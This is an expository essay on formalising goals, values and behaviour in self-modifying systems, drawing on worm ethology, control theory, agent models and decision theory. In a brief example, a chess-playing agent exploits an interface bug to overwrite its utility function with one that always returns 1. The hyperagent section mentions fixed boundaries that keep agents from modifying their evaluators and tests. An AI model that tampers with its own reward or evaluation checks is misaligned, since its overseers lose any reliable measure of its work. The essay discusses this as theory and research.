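# Formalising the Goals and Values of Self-Modifying Autonomous Systems

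## Self-modifying systems and the question of formalising their goals

A self-modifying system changes the rules by which it acts, and sometimes the aims those rules serve. Organisms do something similar over their lifetimes, and since the mid-2020s some software agents have done it by editing their own source code. People describe such systems in human terms, saying, for example, that an animal is looking for food or a program is trying to pass its tests. Researchers have asked since at least the 1940s whether mathematics can capture these terms.

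To formalise a notion is to replace it with a mathematical definition that settles which cases fall under it. The model is Alan Turing's work on computation in the 1930s. Mathematicians already understood the idea of a procedure one can carry out mechanically, but could prove little about it. Turing defined it and could then prove that some problems have no such procedure. Nobody has given a comparable definition of "goal" or "value" that is generally accepted, and self-modifying systems make these notions harder to define because a system's goal may change while it runs.

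Three systems illustrate the question. The first is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has roughly a thousand cells, some three hundred of them neurons. The second is a household thermostat, which switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The third is a software agent, a program that calls a language model to choose its steps, works on tasks such as repairing code, and can rewrite the files it is made of.

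The words "adaptive" and "autonomous" need careful definition before any mathematics. *Autonomy and adaptiveness* (Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter, 1994), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls a system adaptive if it can alter its relations with its surroundings when those surroundings change. The report excludes feedback devices such as thermostats, because they cannot modify their own rules or criteria and do not learn. It also uses "autonomous" in a stronger sense than robotics does. An autonomous system keeps itself going without outside help, sets its own goals and chooses which problems to solve. A robot that drives a nail into a given spot without supervision would be at best "quasi-autonomous", because someone else set that goal. A software agent that can rewrite itself far more thoroughly than any worm is in a similar position, because other people give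 it its tasks.

### The basic agent model

Most of the formal literature starts from a simple model in which an agent and an environment take turns. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as follows. At step $t$, the agent produces an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, also from a finite set. The history $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. For the thermostat, the actions are "on" and "off" and the percepts are "cold" and "warm", so a short history might be "on, cold, on, warm, off, warm".

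A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. The thermostat's policy depends only on the last percept. A belief $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. It is a model of the environment and may be wrong. A utility function $u$ assigns each history a number, here between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for preferred histories. The thermostat's utility could be 1 whenever the last percept is "warm" and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, where a reward signal arrives as part of the percept, the utility is the last reward.

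A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the future counts. The total utility of a run is

$$u(h_1) + \gamma\, u(h_2) + \gamma^2 u(h_3) + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a warm room ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as a warm room now, and no run can total more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Since the agent cannot know which percepts will come, the theory works with expectations. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and following $\pi$ from then on, is

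$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V^\pi(hae)\,\big], \qquad V^\pi(h) = Q^\pi(h,\pi(h)),$$

where the expectation runs over the next percept $e$ according to the belief $\rho$. In words: the utility one expects next, plus the discounted value of everything after it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

Only the policy defines the agent here. The mathematics does not require the device to contain a belief or a utility function, and a strip of metal that bends with the temperature contains neither.

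### Learning and self-modification

Everitt and colleagues count a learning program as following a single policy throughout, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It corrects the table after every step and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, so after a thousand steps it acts quite differently from how it began. But the history so far determines the table, by a rule that the programmer fixed at the start, and the table determines the action. The whole mapping from history to action is therefore one function, which stays the same from the first step.

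The same goes for simple animal learning. Gaveau and colleagues describe an animal that is attracted to one odour and repelled by another. If the two often occur together, the animal can learn to treat the attractive odour as a signal of the repulsive one and flee even when it smells only the attractive odour. If a fixed rule of association produces that change, the animal has followed the same policy all along.

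Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving every action two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t, p_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ acts on the world and $p_{t+1}$ names the policy that will choose the next action. The initial policy therefore chooses only the first action. Its successor chooses the next one and may name another successor in turn. An agent leaves itself unmodified by naming its current policy again at each step. The natural names are computer programs, written as strings of text. The model needs names because a policy is a function of histories and histories now contain choices of policy, so a set of actions that included every policy would have to be larger than itself. Some policies will always lack a name, so an agent in this model cannot adopt every possible policy.

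In a variant, the second part of the action is a new utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The paper gives the example of a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent send a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

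If the initial policy and the interpreter that turns names into policies are fixed, a self-modifying agent's actions are again a function of what has happened so far. The first policy determines the second, which together with the first percept determines the next action and the third policy, and so on. A program that rewrites itself and a program that only learns can therefore have the same input-output behaviour, meaning they would respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs. They differ in how they produce their actions. This difference still matters because an agent that weighs its options must predict its own later actions, and it will predict them badly if it assumes that it will still be following its present policy.

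The line is easier to see in software. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces recent agents that edit themselves and test the result back to that design. Under the working criterion in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a change counts if it persists and alters how the agent solves later tasks, so rewriting its own debugging routine qualifies but repairing a customer's program does not. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) define self-modifying agents as those that can alter the components governing their own future learning and decisions. These components include how the agent learns, such as its rule for updating on evidence or its procedure for accepting edits, as well as its policy and utility function.

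Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a system of this kind. A hyperagent is one editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. Its opening instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. During the experiments, these programs added a performance tracker and a lasting memory of what earlier edits had achieved. To test whether the self-improvement procedure itself had improved, the researchers moved hyperagents developed on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading olympiad mathematics. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for fifty rounds. The best graders reached a median score of 0.63, against 0 for those produced by the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.62, while moving only the task agent gave 0.10,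 although with an interval reaching 0.56. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the procedure for making changes.

The hyperagent could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing which variants produce the next ones. Zhang and colleagues remark that every implemented system has some fixed boundary. In terms of the basic model, their system changes its policy and its way of learning, while the researchers decide what counts as success. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) sets a similar boundary with an instruction in each self-modification prompt not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure.

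### Whose goal is it?

If a goal is a state that a system's activity tends to bring about or keep, a thermostat has one. The modern version of this idea comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, and treats it as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. The essay defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and deliberately leaves out internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and the typical mechanism is negative feedback, in which the system uses the remaining error to correct its movement. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even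 though somebody designed it for a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow applied the same analysis to machines and organisms, and admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

On this view the thermostat's purpose is intrinsic to it. Gaveau and colleagues argue instead that an artificial system's purposes belong to its designer. They use "specification" to mean a relation that a designer imposes on a system, could have chosen differently, and may fail to secure. If the thermostat lets the room go cold, the householder gets cold but the thermostat is unaffected. The worm, by contrast, uses up energy even when it does nothing, so it will soon die if it stops finding food. A goal is a system's own in large part because failing to meet it has consequences for that system.

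Natural selection set the worm's goals, just as an engineer set the thermostat's. The report still distinguishes the two because the worm bears the consequences of success or failure, wherever its goals came from. The software agent is harder to classify. A hyperagent that scores badly is less likely to become the parent of later variants, so its success matters. But the effect is on its line of descent, and the program does not have to find the electricity that keeps it running.

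This disagreement leads to two kinds of description. An externalist description takes the standpoint of a designer or observer. The report's example from computer science is equating a process with the set of observations one can make of it. A policy, which lists what the agent does after each history, is externalist in the same way. An internalist description describes the system in terms of how it evaluates and generates its own actions. Inspecting the system's internals is not enough to produce one, because an observer can still read his own meanings into what he finds. An internalist description does not presuppose consciousness, and the report calls for one even of *C. elegans*, to which it attributes no volition. The report objects to externalist descriptions only when they are made the foundation.

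### The 1994 report and its choice

Bernard Gaveau was a mathematician in Paris, and Charles Rockland and Sanjoy Mitter worked at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. They started from Rockland's research programme, which used the worm *C. elegans* as a model of a complex system. According to them, most researchers on the worm regarded it as a tiny machine that had happened to evolve. They thought this was a mistake and held that no purely mechanistic account could express the worm's principles of organisation, but they denied invoking a vital force.

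The long-term aim was a mathematical framework whose concepts would do for autonomous systems what laws of nature do for physics. Its central topic would be coherence, meaning how a system keeps its many activities from working against one another. The report does not contain this framework. It calls its treatment "pre-technical" and its borrowed vocabulary "pointers" to notions that are still ill-defined. It argues for its positions at length, often with conviction, but proves no theorems about them.

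The report's fifth chapter opens with the choice that matters most here, which is how a theory should treat behaviours. "Behaviour" there means behavioural units, named pieces of conduct such as food-seeking or escape, rather than the complete set of responses that a policy records. The report finds that these units resist the usual sort of formal definition because they depend on context and on the animal's history. Theorists must then either develop richer formalisms or give behaviours "epiphenomenal status" in the theory, treating them as by-products that accompany a process without affecting it. A theory of the worm that took the second course would have terms for its internal variables, its neural activity and the processes by which it evaluates outcomes. "Food-seeking" would be a label that observers attach to some of the results, and no law or definition in the theory would mention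 it.

The authors suspect that goals and values, being more openly internalist, may be easier to formalise than behaviour, and they sketch a "value system" based on the organism's need to maintain itself. They also doubt that organisms run mainly on algorithms. If they are right, that would limit what any such formalism could deliver.

### Four tests for a formalisation

A choice between formalisms needs some standard of success, and four tests will do for most purposes.

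A definition should lead two competent people to agree on whether it applies to a given system. The definition of purpose in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not meet this standard, as the paper admits, because it depends heavily on the phrase "may be interpreted".

A formal definition of having a goal should also exclude some systems. Defining a system as having a goal whenever its policy is optimal for some utility function excludes none, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. Everitt and colleagues note a construction that shows this, although they use it for another purpose. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 if it is not. Under this definition, even a broken thermostat that never switches on has a goal, just as a working one does.

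A definition of a self-modifying system's goal must still apply after the system changes itself. A definition that equates the goal with the contents of a particular file fails as soon as the system reorganises its files. Learning theory has a related difficulty. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that the classical theory typically fixes the learning mechanism in advance, whereas self-modification changes the object of analysis.

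Finally, a formalisation should help somebody to foresee what the system will do in new circumstances, or to build one that does what they intend. Either is enough, because Gaveau and colleagues expected a theory of autonomous systems to be less concerned with sharp prediction than physics is, but did expect it to help engineers.

These demands are in tension, especially exclusion and survival. One construction gives every policy a utility function for which it is optimal. This construction survives any rewrite an agent could perform because it works for whatever policy the agent ends up with, but for the same reason it excludes nothing.

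## Why behaviour is hard to define exactly

The 1994 report questions whether behavioural units such as food-seeking can be formally defined. It argues against the obvious approach, which is to define each unit as a set of sequences of elementary actions, such as moving forward a fixed distance or turning by a small angle. An animal's behaviour over an afternoon is a long sequence of these actions, and food-seeking is the set of all shorter sequences that count as food-seeking. Anyone who has the set can check whether a given sequence is in it. Logicians call such a definition extensional because it defines a term by specifying everything the term applies to.

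### The argument in five premises

Gaveau and colleagues do not number their steps, but their argument comes to this:

1. *Observers lend their own intentions to the animal.* Someone who watches an animal approach food infers that it is hungry, and the label "food-seeking" already contains the inference.
2. *A stream of actions has no unique division into units.* Sometimes the natural criterion is a goal, and sometimes it is the part of the body the animal uses. Even the elementary actions depend on the level of description, since one small turn of the body is also a great many contractions of muscle fibres.
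3. *The same actions can belong to different units*, depending on the animal's metabolism, its history and the context.
4. *Nobody can put a learning animal in exactly the same situation twice.* The observer cannot fully control its internal state, and the first experience will probably have changed it.
5. *Units emerge from the working of the whole animal.* Its nervous system does not contain one ready-made module for wandering and another for seeking shelter.

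They conclude that behavioural units have no extensional definition and do not form equivalence classes, which are groups such that every action sequence belongs to exactly one. They do not deny that behaviours "have some reality", and they accept that some invertebrate behaviours are stereotyped.

### The detour and the chance meal

How an observer describes behaviour depends on what he knows about the animal and its surroundings. For example, an animal smells food and heads straight for it, goes around a hot zone on the way, and then continues directly to the food. The natural description is food-seeking, then avoidance, then food-seeking again. But an observer who doesn't know that the hot zone is there, or that heat repels this animal, sees only a single curved path, and nobody has a complete list of what repels a given animal.

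Knowing about the heat does not settle where to divide the path into behaviours. While the animal skirts the hot zone, it is presumably still heading for the food, since it comes out on the far side. One could call the whole path "food-seeking with avoidance", but Gaveau and colleagues ask how to build that compound from the two simpler units. Joining sequences end to end does not work, because the middle stretch is typical of neither unit alone. An animal that met the heat with no food nearby would have no reason to curve round to the other side. One could add a separate set for every combination, but the list would grow with everything the animal might encounter.

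In the second example, an animal that is wandering about, not particularly hungry, happens on a piece of food and eats it. A hungry animal could make exactly the same movements because it is looking for food. Call this sequence of movements $s$ and the proposed set of food-seeking sequences $F$. If $s$ is in $F$, the definition wrongly classifies the first animal as seeking food, and if $s$ is not in $F$, it wrongly classifies the second as not seeking food, so no choice of $F$ is right about both. The detour example might only show that the boundaries of food-seeking are blurred, but this one shows that whether an animal is seeking food is not a function of its movements.

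The formaliser can respond by adding information to the sequences. If each element of $F$ pairs a sequence of movements with a level of hunger, the definition distinguishes the two animals. A long enough history might do the same, because the time since the last meal is a good indicator of hunger. Gaveau and colleagues anticipated this approach and doubted that context could be added as an extra slot in a fixed template, because nobody can list the relevant contexts in advance. They did not prove that it couldn't be. Still, a definition of food-seeking that mentions hunger depends on an internal condition, which somebody has to define too.

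### The regress of priorities

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the "subsumption architecture", in which an engineer builds modules that each generate one behaviour and wires in an order of priority among them. When two modules compete for the robot's motors, the one with higher priority controls them. In the same chapter of the report, Gaveau and colleagues object that a robot with a fixed order cannot learn new priorities, let alone new behaviours. If the designer lets the order change, changing a priority becomes another behaviour that needs a place in the order, and the designer has to specify when it takes priority over keeping the existing order. The rule for this can also be fixed or changeable, so the same problem recurs one level higher.

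The report later weakens much of this argument. It describes a parallel regress in animals, which must choose between reflex, learned response and planning, and so must somehow choose how to choose. It calls this regress "apparent rather than real". An animal may need only two or three levels. It uses up energy even when it does nothing, so it cannot deliberate for ever, and a module that keeps issuing a fruitless command may tire and stop. If the animal bumps into an obstacle too often, pain makes it give up.

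An engineer can avoid the regress in some of the same ways. A robot could have one fixed rule that reorders its priorities according to the state of its battery, with no rule above that one. In Q-learning, similarly, a fixed rule keeps changing a table of preferences. So the regress shows that a system cannot have every priority open to revision by a further priority, but it does not show that changing priorities are impossible to describe formally. The remaining objection is about waste. If a robot gives up a behaviour, the module dedicated to it sits idle, whereas Gaveau and colleagues expect a nervous system to put the tissue to other uses.

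### How biologists use the word

If observers bring their own ideas to what they watch, we would expect them to disagree. In *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) found more than 25 operationally distinct definitions of behaviour in the biological literature, and over a hundred works that did not define it but, in their view, should have. They then asked members of three scientific societies which of 20 phenomena were behaviour, and whether they agreed with 13 general statements about it. Of the 174 respondents, 124 described themselves as professionals in behavioural biology.

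Nearly everyone accepted geese flying in a V (99% approval, with "unsure" counting as half) and a spider building a web (97%) as behaviour, and nearly everyone rejected a beetle swept away by a current (5%). Opinion was more divided on a chameleon changing colour in sunlight (57%), a plant bending its leaves towards light (48%) and a heart beating harder after a nightmare (34%). No question produced a unanimous answer. 52% of respondents contradicted themselves, and the rate among professionals was almost the same, at 51%. For example, of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always involves muscles, 18 also counted a sponge pumping water, although sponges have no muscles.

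Levitis and colleagues then proposed defining behaviour as "the internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions) of whole living organisms" to stimuli, excluding changes better understood as development. They acknowledge that this definition does not settle the nightmare case. It also excludes a person's decision to do nothing tomorrow if it rains, which 80% of survey respondents counted as behaviour.

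The word "living" also excludes software agents, and people disagree about whether those can behave. Calhoun and El Hady (2023), in *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*, asked academics in many fields 48 questions and received 455 responses. On 43 of the questions, fewer than 80% gave the same answer, and "Can computer programs behave?" was among the most disputed. Unlike Levitis and colleagues, they concluded that individuals are consistent but disagree with each other. Their evidence is that a statistical model could predict a person's answers from that person's other answers with an average accuracy of 63%. This is better than chance, but individuals could still be quite inconsistent.

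Both surveys concern what counts as behaviour at all. They support the first premise only indirectly, because biologists could disagree about sweating and sponges and still fully agree about when a mouse is escaping. *Changes in Postural Syntax Characterize Sensory Modulation and Natural Variation* (2015), a study of worm movement, is more relevant. It mentions that when ethologists score an animal against a list of categories, the choice of categories can introduce bias, and different observers can score differently.

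### Letting a machine find the units

Computational ethology tries to divide behaviour into units without relying on a human observer's judgement. A camera films the animal, software converts its posture in each frame into numbers, and an algorithm looks for recurring patterns. If several algorithms found the same units in the same animal, that would cast doubt on the premise that a stream of actions has no unique division.

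One widely used method sorts an animal's movements into units by mapping them. *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies* (2013) applied it to flies, and *Temporal processing and context dependency in C. elegans mechanosensation* (2018) applied it to 2,284 animal-hours of worm recordings. The worm researchers sampled 50,000 moments, described each with 126 numbers, and used an algorithm to place them on a flat map with similar moments close together. Crowded parts of the map represented movements the worms made often. A "watershed" procedure treated these parts as hills and drew borders along the valleys between them, and each region became a unit with a name like "Forward 3". The method still relies on an observer's judgement, however. In the fly study, the researchers watched the films to decide what kind of movement each region represented.

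In *Searching for motifs in the behaviour of larval Drosophila melanogaster*, Szigeti, Deogade and Webb (2015) divided recordings of fly larvae and *C. elegans* worms into short actions. They reduced each posture to three numbers and cut the recording wherever a weighted sum of those numbers reached a minimum, which gave 11,613 actions for the larvae and 22,066 for the worms. They then grouped actions of similar shape, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups. This produced two groups for the larvae, a "run cast" and a "turning manoeuvre". The human expert had used three labels, so the researchers counted a turning manoeuvre as a match for either of two of them. On that basis, agreement with the expert was 0.72 for larvae and 0.82 for worms, where 1 is perfect.

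Many actions did not fall clearly into any group. To test whether the method caused this ambiguity, the researchers ran it on a simulated maggot programmed to switch between separate states. They concluded from the comparison that the ambiguity was not inherent in the method, and that the living animals' states blend into one another more than biologists generally assume. Gallagher, Bjorness and colleagues (2013) had reached a similar view of the worm in *The Geometry of Locomotive Behavioral States in C. elegans*. Their model recovered the three familiar states of roaming, dwelling and quiescence, along with a continuum of intermediates, and they suggested treating the three as extremes that the worm can mix in any proportion.

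The newest worm study, *Aging-related behavioral defects in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), extracted seven elementary patterns of movement, added a label for travel direction, and got eleven regions from the map method. A second clustering method, applied to the original measurements instead of the flat map, recovered the major regions but not exactly the same borders, and split one region into several. An earlier study also used seven elementary patterns, but the two sets do not match. The 2026 set has no pattern for crawling backwards, possibly because this strain of worm did less of it.

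Mouse studies let one compare more methods on the same films. Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, ran four popular programs on their recordings:

| Program | Who sets the number of units | Units | Median length of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SOiD | the program | 12 | 0.44 s |
| Keypoint-MoSeq | the program | 24 | 0.72 s |
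| BFA | the user | 25 | 0.68 s |
| VAME | the user | 40 | 0.46 s |

Mlost and colleagues could not compare how well the programs detect rearing, when a mouse stands up on its hind legs, because the programs had no common unit for it. VAME spread rearing over four units, two of which also included other behaviour. BFA had one unit for the start of a rear and another for the end. Comparing the units with human labels did not show which program was best either. B-SOiD and Keypoint-MoSeq matched the labels about equally well, although one had found twice as many units as the other.

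One would expect that pattern if several levels of detail were reasonable and nothing in the films favoured one over the others. *From eye to AI* (2025), a review of work on rodents, gives the example of "attack", which a program may treat as one unit or as a lunge, a bite and a chase. In *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (2026), two automatic methods switched rapidly between units during what human labellers had marked as a single bout, such as a chase. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis* (2026) warns that the terms "motifs", "syllables" and "states" are tied to particular methods and are not necessarily equivalent.

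*MICE* (2026) reports that agreement between Keypoint-MoSeq's units and human labels was close to zero on one set of mouse recordings. Most of the labels name something that happens between two animals, such as an attack or a mount, but Keypoint-MoSeq analyses one animal's posture at a time. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how well the program segments movement. It does illustrate the premise that the same actions can belong to different units, because a mouse's own movements may not show whether it is attacking.

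Gaveau and colleagues responded to such work in a footnote written before most of it existed. They accept that more data and better analysis should make models of behaviour more lifelike, and they suggest one way to define units mathematically, as the regions where a dynamical system tends to settle. But they call any such definition "highly model-dependent, and in no sense canonical".

Three decades of results mostly support the footnote's claims about the number of units and the location of their borders. They give less support to its claims about the coarse distinctions, since worm studies with quite different methods keep finding forward movement and turning. The footnote is also unclear about what it takes to formalise something. A clustering program with fixed settings determines which cases fall under each unit, and two people who run it on the same film with the same starting values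 will get the same result. Many exact definitions of behavioural units therefore exist, but nothing in the animal makes one of them the right one. The worm and fly units described here are also kinds of movement, and none of them is food-seeking or escape. The label "food-seeking" was meant to identify what a movement is for.

### Repetition, change and built-in units

In the basic agent model, the fourth premise is trivially true because a history only gets longer, so no agent meets the same history twice. This would matter little for an animal if its responses stayed much the same, and over short periods they often do. *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales* (2023) presents a model of the worm in which the next posture depends only on the recent past, and describes the simulated movement as "virtually indistinguishable" from real movement. But on a plate without food,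 real worms change how often they break off a run to reorient over time, and the model does not reproduce that change.

Over longer periods, the units of behaviour can stop fitting. When Zeng and colleagues put one-day-old and nine-day-old adult worms on the same map, the two groups occupied almost completely separate regions. They therefore drew the map from the young worms alone and placed the old ones on it. Some old worms then repeatedly left the "forward" regions while the films showed them crawling steadily forward. Ageing is not self-modification, but in both cases a definition fitted to a system may misdescribe it after it changes.

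The premise that behaviour cannot be repeated exactly holds for animals but not for software. An engineer can save a program's complete state, run it, then restore that state and run it again with the same inputs and random numbers. A self-modifying agent will then repeat its behaviour exactly, including the changes it makes to itself. Whether such an agent's behaviour can be repeated depends in practice on access to the saved state, so the argument has to rest on its other premises.

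The claim that units emerge is the most empirical of the five. Gaveau and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to research on each species to find out how far a given behaviour is prewired. The simulated maggot of Szigeti and colleagues offers a partial test. The same method should give different results for a system with built-in states and a system without them, and it did give different results for the real larvae and the simulated one. However, a system that moves smoothly may still have separate controllers inside, because a heavy or flexible body will blur the change from one command to the next. The claim is false for engineered systems whose designers built the units in. Gaveau and colleagues mention a simulated insect by Randall Beer that follows edges because he wired in edge-following. They claim only that a system made entirely in this way would not be adaptive.

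### Two exact definitions that work

Mathematicians can still define input-output behaviour. The control theorist Jan Willems proposed describing a system by the trajectories it permits. A system is a triple $(T, W, \mathcal{B})$, where $T$ is the set of times, $W$ is the set of values the observed variables can take, and $\mathcal{B}$, the behaviour, is the set of permitted trajectories, each a function from $T$ to $W$. For the household thermostat, $W$ contains pairs made of a heater setting and a room reading. The behaviour $\mathcal{B}$ contains every sequence in which the heater is on after each "cold" and off after each "warm". It includes "on, cold, on, warm, off, warm" but no sequence that begins "on, cold, off". The room also has a behaviour, and connecting the thermostat to the room leaves only the trajectories that both permit, which form the intersection of the two sets.

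In this approach, as Gaveau and colleagues note, the state of a system is secondary, and one can construct it from the behaviour. Automata theory has a standard way to do so, called Nerode equivalence. Two histories $x$ and $y$ lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both:

$$x \sim y \quad\text{if, for every continuation } z,\quad xz \text{ is permitted} \iff yz \text{ is permitted}.$$

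The thermostat has two states once it has taken a reading, because only the last reading affects what it can do next. These states are true equivalence classes, unlike behavioural units. The construction also makes the fourth premise exact. If every difference in a system's experience affects what it may do later, no two histories are equivalent, so every class has a single member.

Computer scientists needed a finer notion of equivalence for programs that interact. For example, suppose two drinks machines each take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. The first lets the customer choose, while in the second, inserting the coin randomly fixes which drink is available. Both permit the same sequences, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but only the second can leave a customer who has paid unable to get tea. Bisimulation, on which Robin Milner's calculus of communicating systems relies, distinguishes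 them. A relation $R$ between the states of two systems is a bisimulation if, whenever $p\,R\,q$ and $p$ can perform an action $a$ and become $p'$, then $q$ can also perform $a$ and become some $q'$ with $p'\,R\,q'$, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Two systems are equivalent if some bisimulation relates their starting states. Less formally, a tester cannot tell them apart even by returning to earlier states and trying other actions. The tester needs this ability because getting tea from the second machine once would not reveal that it differs from the first.

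These definitions still work when a system modifies itself. If the state includes the text of the current program, a rewrite is a change of state like any other, and a program that rewrites itself can be bisimilar to one that only learns. Two people who apply the same definition correctly must also reach the same verdict. The definitions therefore do well on two of the four tests for a formalisation, agreement and surviving change.

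Gaveau and colleagues reject both as foundations for a theory of organisms. They are uncomfortable with the idea of a "behaviour space" that exists in full before the animal has done anything, and they find Milner's equivalence too sharp for systems in which some vagueness is intrinsic. They don't think blurring sharp categories produces the right kind of vagueness, and they object to fuzzy logic for the same reason. This objection would also apply to the probabilities that Szigeti and colleagues attach to their groups. Gaveau and colleagues also report a practical difficulty with a version of Milner's calculus: when they tried it on one of his own textbook examples, the number of states exploded.

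Defining behaviour exactly is difficult in practice because a complete description must cover every sequence of percepts an agent can meet. An agent that receives one of two percepts at each step can meet more than a billion sequences in thirty steps. The other objections show that the definitions capture something other than what an ethologist means by a behaviour, not that the definitions are faulty.

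The gap between the two would remain even if the complete description were available. Two biologists who had a worm's full set of trajectories and agreed on every one would make the same predictions. They could still disagree about whether the detour around the heat was one act or three, because the trajectories don't mark where one act ends and another begins. This is why input-output behaviour is easy to formalise and behavioural units are not, and why Gaveau and colleagues considered making the units secondary in their theory. The chance meal is easier to deal with, because the full set includes what the same animal would have done if the food had been somewhere else, which is evidence about whether it was looking for food. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour use this kind of evidence, in some cases by treating the system as a transducer, a device that turns a sequence of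 inputs into a sequence of outputs.

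## Goals as a quantity to be maximised

The basic agent model assumes a utility function. Decision theorists start instead with an agent's preferences and ask what conditions these must meet for a utility function to represent them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this question in the 1940s. Reinforcement learning builds on their answer and adds the stronger claim that a running total of rewards can express any goal.

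### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 30% chance of food and a 70% chance of nothing. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a clean statement of the four axioms:

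1. *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$, so preferences do not run in circles.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
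4. *Continuity.* If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_o A(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $A(o)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to outcome $o$. In words, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

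For example, suppose an animal prefers food to nothing, and nothing to a burn. We assign food a utility of 1 and a burn a utility of 0. Continuity implies that the animal is indifferent between getting nothing and a gamble between food and a burn, for some probability of food. If that probability is 0.8, "nothing" has a utility of 0.8. Independence lets us replace "nothing" with this gamble wherever it occurs, so every lottery reduces to some chance of food against a burn. A lottery with a 30% chance of food and a 70% chance of nothing therefore has a utility of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$.

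The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is for a temperature scale, and a different zero and unit would represent the same preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) therefore compare utilities and rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two different functions can express the same goal if they rank everything in the same order. As with the thermostat, no part of the agent has to calculate these utilities.

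### The reward hypothesis

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the outcomes are histories. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*).

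If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four axioms are enough to make this true. Let $x$ be one step of experience, and $hx$ the history $h$ followed by $x$. Define the reward for that step as the change in utility:

$$r(x \mid h) = u(hx) - u(h).$$

The rewards over a run then add up to the utility of the complete history, if the empty history has zero utility. Bowling and colleagues consider this version trivial, and note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Researchers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. It suits the standard algorithms, which calculate each situation's value from the values of those that can follow it. The interesting question is therefore which goals a Markov reward can express.

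### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent only by choosing a Markov reward. In one version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if it makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. They proved that for some combinations of task and environment no such reward exists, and that the same is true for tasks that rank policies or histories.

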